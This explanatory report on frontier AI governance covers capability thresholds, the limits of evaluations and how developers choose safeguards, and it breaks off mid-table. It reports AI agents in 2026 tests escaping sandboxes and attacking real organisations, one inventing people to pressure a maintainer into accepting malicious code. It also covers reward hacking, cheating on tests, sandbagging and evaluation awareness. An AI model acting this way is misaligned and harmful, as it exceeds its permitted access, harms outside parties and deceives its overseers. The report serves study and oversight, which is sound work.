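# Governing frontier AI systems that existing evaluations cannot measure

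## How AI developers govern by testing, and what happened in 2026

Frontier AI governance deals with the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A frontier system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI model together with the tools and settings it runs with. These systems often have abilities that no earlier system had, which makes their risks especially hard to assess, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance* points out.

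The companies that build frontier systems govern them mainly by testing. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, which are tests meant to show what it can do or how it tends to behave, and they use the results to decide who can have access to it and what protections it needs. The results are much less useful when a model scores near the top of every test or has an ability that nobody thought to test for. Events in the summer of 2026 also showed that a model could do real damage while its developer was still testing it.

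### From training run to release

Developers build a frontier model in stages, which overlap in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, developers first collect and clean data such as text and images, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

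Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. An important part of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards whatever earned reward. An RL environment consists of a task, the tools for doing it and a rule for scoring the attempt. If the scoring rule is flawed, the model may learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can return to an earlier version.

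Developers then connect the model to other components, such as filters, web access and software that lets it act over many steps as an agent. A company can use the resulting system internally, and some models are never released to the public. A public release can mean opening an online service or publishing the weights for anyone to download. Developers continue to fine-tune the model and add tools after release.

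Developers can intervene at each of these points. Before pretraining, they can filter dangerous material out of the data. During reinforcement learning, they can repair or remove a bad environment, or abandon part of a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. During internal use, a company can limit which employees and agents have access and monitor what the agents do, but outsiders usually know little about this stage. At release, it can restrict the model to vetted users or hold it back. After release, a company that runs the model as an online service can still close accounts and tighten filters, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

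### The threshold-and-safeguard rule

To decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, developers usually start with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI system to severe harm. For example, a person with basic scientific training might make a biological weapon with a model's help. The developer works out what the model would have to be able to do for that to happen and sets this as a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the stronger safeguards apply. Safeguards are measures that make misuse or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful, such as protecting the model's weights from theft or blocking requests for weapons advice.

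Evaluators then test the model, trying to bring out everything it can do with good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes extra training. This is called elicitation. If the results put the model over the threshold, the developer must have the stronger safeguards in place before going ahead. If the safeguards are not ready, many policies require the developer to hold back the release or, at the most dangerous levels, to stop development. Policy researchers call such promises if-then commitments.

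The wording of a threshold largely determines what a test has to measure. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI set the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at meaningful help to a novice, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could offer. Evaluators therefore need to measure how much the model helps a person carry out a task. This is slower and more expensive than scoring the model on a biology exam, which would not settle whether it had reached the threshold.

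Three company documents made the rule standard:

- Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, matching rising levels of dangerous ability with rising standards of security and protection.
- OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities by severity and ties release and further development to the result.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, centres on "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need in order to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path.

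All three companies have since revised their documents. Governments took up the idea early. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, put "responsible capability scaling" first among nine processes. Under this process, developers should set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each one, and be prepared to pause if the measures are missing. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.

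By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine policies included capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development, but only seven included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. This is a weakness because a test that underestimates a model's abilities can place a dangerous model below the threshold.

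### What the rule takes for granted

A developer who follows this rule assumes that a test for the dangerous ability exists and that it would reveal the ability if the model had it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, treats this as a question of validity, meaning that an evaluation has to measure the ability it is meant to measure. Without validity, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test missed it, so the developer cannot rule the ability out with enough confidence.

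The assumption can fail because no test exists. Evaluators can build tests only for dangers someone has imagined, and people use general-purpose systems in too many ways for anyone to list every failure in advance. A new ability may also appear before anyone has agreed on how to measure it.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate one model from another. Such scores show the least a model can do, but don't put an upper limit on its ability. Cybersecurity testing has moved quickly for this reason. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges, and by the time of Claude Mythos 5 it was also using benchmarks in which models must find previously unknown software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has been building increasingly hard cyber evaluations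 since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A test can also measure what it was designed to measure without predicting how a model performs in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". Models that do well on tidy test questions often do worse on messy real work, so a score may exaggerate their usefulness. Scores can also fail to reveal dangers. In one experiment the report cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. A developer can also raise a model's performance after testing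 by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer.

These problems were already affecting decisions in 2025. Several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well the models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had left off the filters that normally block such activity to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face in search of the benchmark's answers.

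The difficulty of the test seems to have contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during it. METR's independent investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, while earlier accounts had assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

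Two details are relevant to the threshold-and-safeguard rule. First, a safeguard that takes effect at release would never have applied to the model behind most of the activity, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Second, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent had forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the wider problem, and cybersecurity testing resumed.

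OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 the company reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to the systems of real organisations. It grouped these six runs into three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the exercises as capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

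Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended. It changed this view after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The company's pre-release audits had not revealed that misbehaviour this serious was possible. Its tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

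AISI's case, made public on August 4, was different because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, to see what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, though it accounted for only 43 of the 122 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models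 improved.

The evaluators in these cases had switched off protections that ordinary users encounter and had told the models to attack something, so the cases do not show how AI systems behave in everyday use. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. But the incidents suggest that serious risk can begin before the public gets access, and they have changed at least one developer's estimate of risk. In the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing the uncertainty that the incidents had created.

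### Governing abilities that tests cannot yet measure

Frontier governance, in the narrower sense used here, is the extra work that developers and regulators take on when they cannot yet measure a system's abilities. It includes extra controls on what models learn, continuous red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses before others do) and faster collection of evidence.

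The 2026 incidents suggest three improvements. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during the run, and that training had then reinforced it. Better control of learning might have caught the problem before any cyber evaluation began. Anthropic's audits missed a weakness that appeared only in an unusual combination of circumstances. A red team might find such weaknesses if it keeps working after the scheduled tests. AISI's judgement about internet access was outdated, which is a reason to gather evidence as fast as models change.

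No agreed standard covers this work. The UK government offered its 2023 list as a "potential menu" for a handful of leading companies, and companies have chosen differently from it. As of December 2025, xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmark scores, while Microsoft used qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while the science was still developing. The same rating can also have different consequences. Under the companies' policies at that time, Meta would not release a model rated "High", while Microsoft would review it further and add more safeguards. Few outside assessments have examined whether companies follow their own policies, and evidence that the policies reduce risk is limited.

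## Checking whether an evaluation still measures the capability

An unchanged evaluation can lose its value as models improve. Before relying on a result, a developer or outside reviewer needs to check which conclusions the score still supports.

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have needed a better prompt, another tool or more attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. When a later project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

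A low score rules out an ability only if elicitation was strong. Even with strong elicitation, a score at the test's ceiling doesn't set an upper limit on the model's ability.

The reviewer can also use the score to decide where to look for faults. If it is high, the reviewer should check for saturation and leaked questions. If it is low, the likely faults are weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance. Whatever the score, the reviewer should ask whether the model recognised that it was being tested, whether the tasks were too short or artificial, and which abilities nobody tested.

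### High scores

Tests become saturated because models improve faster than evaluators can write harder tasks. One sign of saturation is that successive models all score near the maximum. Another is that a new model scores above the threshold for ruling out an ability. Anthropic saw both signs in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model was given 30 attempts at each challenge the company ran from Cybench, a public set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and solved them all. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its cyber benchmarks to track progress. Its staff had also noticed signs of abilities that they had expected only in later models and that the benchmarks did not capture.

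Anthropic's research tests were in a similar state. The company used them to rule out that a model had crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On one set of tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. The score did not show that the model could replace a researcher, but Anthropic had lost its evidence that the model could not. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged that the research tasks no longer gave any evidence that the company's models fell short of the threshold.

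METR has had the same difficulty with its "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. To estimate this, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as "nearly saturated". *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that frontier models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks, and puts METR's central estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

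The usual response to saturation is to write harder tests, but this is slow. METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a suite of longer tasks, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished, according to a reply posted under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*.

Evaluators can sometimes get more information from an existing test by changing the answer format. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer, but when they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*).

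Another option is to test models on real software. Anthropic built a test from flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had both scored near the top of Cybench, but Opus 4.6 turned the Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that comparisons on saturated benchmarks also hid Mythos Preview's large lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in developing attacks. Some of the comparisons had used an earlier, weaker checkpoint, so a reviewer should confirm which version the evaluators tested.

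A high score can also come from leaked answers. Answers to public tests circulate online, where developers may collect them as training data and models with web access may find them during the test. Anthropic warned that this might have inflated the 99.79% that Opus 4.6 scored on a 2025 mathematics competition. On a web-search test called BrowseComp, an improved check found 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, and the agents still solved eight.

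Private questions give some protection against leaks. A model that does much worse on them than on public questions may have seen the public ones before, but the gap does not prove it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR traced the drop to high scores on one group of research tasks, and those scores seemed legitimate.

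Reviewers should also read the transcripts behind the best scores. Mythos Preview cheated on two of Anthropic's research tests in ways the company had not seen before on those tests. Anthropic excluded the runs that involved cheating and had people check every top-scoring attempt.

### Low scores

Weak elicitation can result from limited time, poor tools or a model that refuses dangerous requests. The clearest sign is a score that changes a lot when evaluators change the set-up but keep the same model. One of Anthropic's research tasks requires the model to make a piece of code run faster, and the company estimates that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard supporting software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version. The standard result was also lower than the older Opus 4.5's 252-fold speedup. When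 a newer model does worse than its predecessor, evaluators have reason to suspect their set-up before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

Faults in the test can also lower a score. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, and it reran its tests of Opus 4.6. The company admitted that it had risked underestimating its models because of oversights it discovered late in the process. Even a few unsolvable tasks matter when evaluators want to measure high reliability. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that if unsolvable tasks cap scores at 98%, every model's 99% time horizon will be measured as zero.

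To reduce these problems, Anthropic runs tests repeatedly, tries several checkpoints and counts the best score. It also tests a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide an ability. Outside testers may have tighter limits. Those who tested Mythos Preview on cyberattacks found that it kept improving as it processed more text, up to the limit they had set, so they treated their results as a lower bound. If elicitation remains poor, evaluators should not use the result to rule out a capability. In one test of Opus 4.6's ability to undermine safety testing, elicitation was so weak that Anthropic had little confidence in the result, and it had no other test ready.

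A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognised a test for a dangerous ability, it could do badly to avoid the safeguards that a high score would bring. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 by having another Claude model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and reasoning about holding back. A researcher reviewed the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging.

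Anthropic also compared checkpoints, because a model that learned to hold back partway through training should do worse afterwards. Scores fell markedly on eight of about 200 tasks. Refusals explained three of the drops, and Anthropic found other ordinary explanations for three more. It had no clear explanation for the remaining two, both on tasks related to weapons of mass destruction, but suspected harmless variation. It acknowledged that a model could easily escape these checks by holding back subtly and never stating its intention.

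Evaluators can try to reveal a hidden ability by training the model on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people have examples to train on, and nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has discovered. Developers also need to protect the test from the model being tested. Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software and analyse the results. A misaligned model in that position could distort the measurement of its own abilities, though Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case.

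### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem in tests of how a model tends to behave. A model may recognize a test because the scenario seems artificial. Some models mention the test in their written reasoning, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognized the test.

AISI spent three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research, and Anthropic published the findings. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models, but it was better than they were at recognising evaluations. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models.

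AISI saw no sabotage, but cautioned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. Evaluation awareness could also have changed the tested model's behaviour. AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios, all involving sabotage of safety research. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often on being tested during preliminary work. Apollo and Anthropic agreed that this work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

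Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use. Developers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. Anthropic recorded Opus 4.6's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other a real situation. The difference between the two recordings gave it a pattern associated with being tested. It then weakened that pattern and repeated its behavioural tests.

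Some kinds of misbehaviour, especially co-operation with harmful instructions, rose modestly. This may mean that Opus 4.6 would behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be as cautious with real users as it is in tests.

### Short and artificial tasks

Evaluators tend to use short, well-defined tasks because these are cheaper to run and easier to score, but a model can do well on them and still make basic mistakes at work. Mythos Preview passed all of Anthropic's research thresholds representing up to eight hours of expert work, and two of the three representing 40 hours. In daily use, however, it wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four errors, despite having twice asked for a fact check. On another occasion, it ran about 160 extra experiments, many of them on identical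 code, to try to get a favorable measurement by chance.

An artificial test can also make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. Outside testers had Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network, a job they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. It was the first frontier model to succeed, though it failed to complete another simulation, of industrial equipment. The corporate simulation lacked active defenders and many other features of real networks, so the testers concluded only that the model could attack at least small, weakly protected networks on its own.

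METR's time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is not enough for work in which a single failure has serious consequences. To measure 99% reliability, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. The human completion times are also uncertain. By one estimate, correcting them would lower frontier models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. METR also measures some models late and skips others for lack of capacity, as it notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

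Longer tasks and simulations with active defences would help. Developers can also study real work by examining records of what goes wrong in use and by running uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

### Dangers that nobody tested for

Even when evaluators have thought of a danger, they may not know enough to build a test for it. Anthropic, for example, has a limited understanding of who might make biological weapons and what help they would need, partly because it cannot access restricted information. Evaluators often notice such gaps only when someone uses the model in a new way or something goes wrong.

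Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the misbehaviour in the summer 2026 incidents, although it had already seen milder forms. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic had not been tracking this kind of biased reasoning closely. The runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic is now adding runs of thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents to its tests.

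The audits were also too coarse to settle the choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it more usable. Anthropic has since concluded that it was a mistake to leave out the training that only the other version received.

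Anthropic has added tests based on the incidents to its standard pre-release checks. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The test separates Mythos 5 from the newer models, but the percentages do not predict how often any of them would cause harm in real use. The auditing software was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models acted harmfully only when they correctly thought that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build alignment tests that represent how a model behaves in real use.

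### Staff surveys and the zero-failure bound

Most of Anthropic's research tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to decide that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. The survey asked whether three months of work on tools and supporting software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. At first, 11 had thought it unlikely, three had thought it likely and two had thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and reported that they had either been judging a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

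METR found this unconvincing in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR noted that one of the five never directly answered that the model fell short, and that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, which could have biased the result. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance would have counted as a no. METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its own experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

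Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to with three more months of work. Anthropic did not follow up this time, but suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. It decided that the model was below the newer research threshold mainly from its experience of using the model every day, and was less confident in this decision than in the same decision about any earlier model.

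Even a well-run survey or test has a statistical limit when the count is zero. Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

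If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A system with a million uses a day could fail 300 times a day and still be within that bound. The bound applies only if the tests resemble the uses, so 10,000 short conversations give no bound on failures in tasks that run for a day.

For zero of 16 staff, the same formula gives about 17%, or about 18% for zero of 15 if we leave out the person who never answered directly. Here *p* is the share of staff who hold the view, not the probability that the model can replace a researcher, and the calculation assumes that the respondents were a random sample of staff. All 16 could be wrong for the same reason, for example because none of them had seen what the model could do with better tools.

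### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can make these checks only if developers publish enough about their tests. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None of the developers gave full details of elicitation, which readers need to judge whether a low score is meaningful. None stated clearly what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

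Missing comparisons can also make a result hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Developers who worry about helping attackers could show the full details to an independent reviewer, who would publicly confirm that the elicitation was sound. The study covers only three reports, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time.

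### How far evaluations can be trusted

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that more thorough testing cannot remove some of these limits. They accept that evaluations could in principle show whether people can misuse an existing model, but only if the evaluators are better than any attacker at bringing out its abilities. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing versions without safeguards, but they lose it if someone steals the model's weights. They may also be better than amateurs at bringing out the model's abilities but worse than a well-resourced government.

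Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about predicting what future models will be able to do. Developers hope that milder abilities will appear before the dangerous ones, as a warning that gives them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart reply that the gap between the two may be shorter than the time between tests, or that both may appear together.

They see the greatest difficulty with AI systems that act on their own. A misaligned system might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out. Evaluators can tempt a system to misbehave, but good behaviour in such tests does not prove that it is safe. On this view, a test result can mark the latest point at which a developer must act, but developers should not rely mainly on evaluations to assure safety.

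Imperfect tests still have considerable value under this argument, as Barnett and Thiergart accept. A real success is strong evidence of ability even if the test missed much else. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners working on cyber defence because of how the model performed against real software.

Tests can also show a trend when individual scores have become hard to interpret. Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single scale that measures both model ability and test difficulty. On that scale, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where the company divided the timeline. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest model, but progress sped up wherever the company placed the dividing point. The figures cannot show whether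 that pace will continue.

Developers can also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk (*System Card*, 2026). This does not require an upper limit on the new model's abilities, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

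## Choosing safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Developers still have to choose safeguards when testing leaves it unclear whether a model has a dangerous ability. The choice depends heavily on what they assume until there is proof, because that assumption determines who has to produce the evidence.

### Who bears the burden of proof

A developer can assume that a dangerous capability is absent until a test shows it. Anyone who wants stronger safeguards, usually the company's own safety staff or outside researchers, must then prove that the capability is present. This keeps costs down and avoids disrupting ordinary users, but every weakness in the tests makes release more likely.

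The developer can instead presume that the model has the capability until someone rules it out. Anyone who wants lighter safeguards must then show that the model falls below the threshold, so weak tests leave stronger safeguards in place. The developer may pay for safeguards that a harmless model doesn't need, and those safeguards may hinder legitimate work by biologists and security engineers.

Anthropic adopted this presumption in October 2024. Its policy had previously relied on tests specified in advance, which Anthropic came to think could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that version 2.0 required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, says the company has similarly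 treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

A developer can also judge the overall risk without a fixed threshold, weighing the model's abilities, its safeguards, the likely attackers and the benefits of release together. It then has to argue in writing that the risk is acceptable. In principle the developer still bears the burden of proof, but this means little unless someone else can reject the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate.

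### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the first time it had released a model on a precautionary basis. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such people significant help. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but could not do so for Opus 4 because the model's knowledge was so much greater.

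The safeguards included classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers for weapons-related content, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic found them feasible at a reasonable cost, but the evidence about the danger did not become much clearer. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

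Anthropic handled the automation of research differently. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risks from misalignment for any model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report gave readers much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, and its publication did not depend on a doubtful yes-or-no decision.

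OpenAI faced the same problem in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its upcoming models would probably reach the "High" level, partly because they could work on their own for longer. A model at this level removes obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level. Because it could not rule this out, it treated the model as High and applied the associated cybersecurity safeguards for the first time.

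### Astra and the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the level above High. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two descriptions of a Critical model, either of which is enough:

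- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI did not specify which description Astra might meet, as SiliconANGLE pointed out in *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell what finding would confirm or dispel the suspicion.

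OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra without waiting for a firmer answer about the model's capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the release delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

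OpenAI applied the same presumption to individual alarms. Under the policy described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

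On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

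These attacks demonstrated the ability directly, but the conclusion still required some judgement because the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system.

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. It had to protect against attackers using Astra and against Astra taking unauthorised actions itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the test behind the Hugging Face incident, giving the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

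OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. This judgement also rested largely on tests, which can mislead about safeguards as well as abilities. One safeguard was monitoring the model's written reasoning, but Astra's system card reported that such monitoring had become substantially less reliable, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

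### What the company frameworks now require

The three leading developers have different rules for when the evidence is unclear. The Google DeepMind rules discussed here are from its September 2025 revision.

| Company | When the evidence is unclear | When safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
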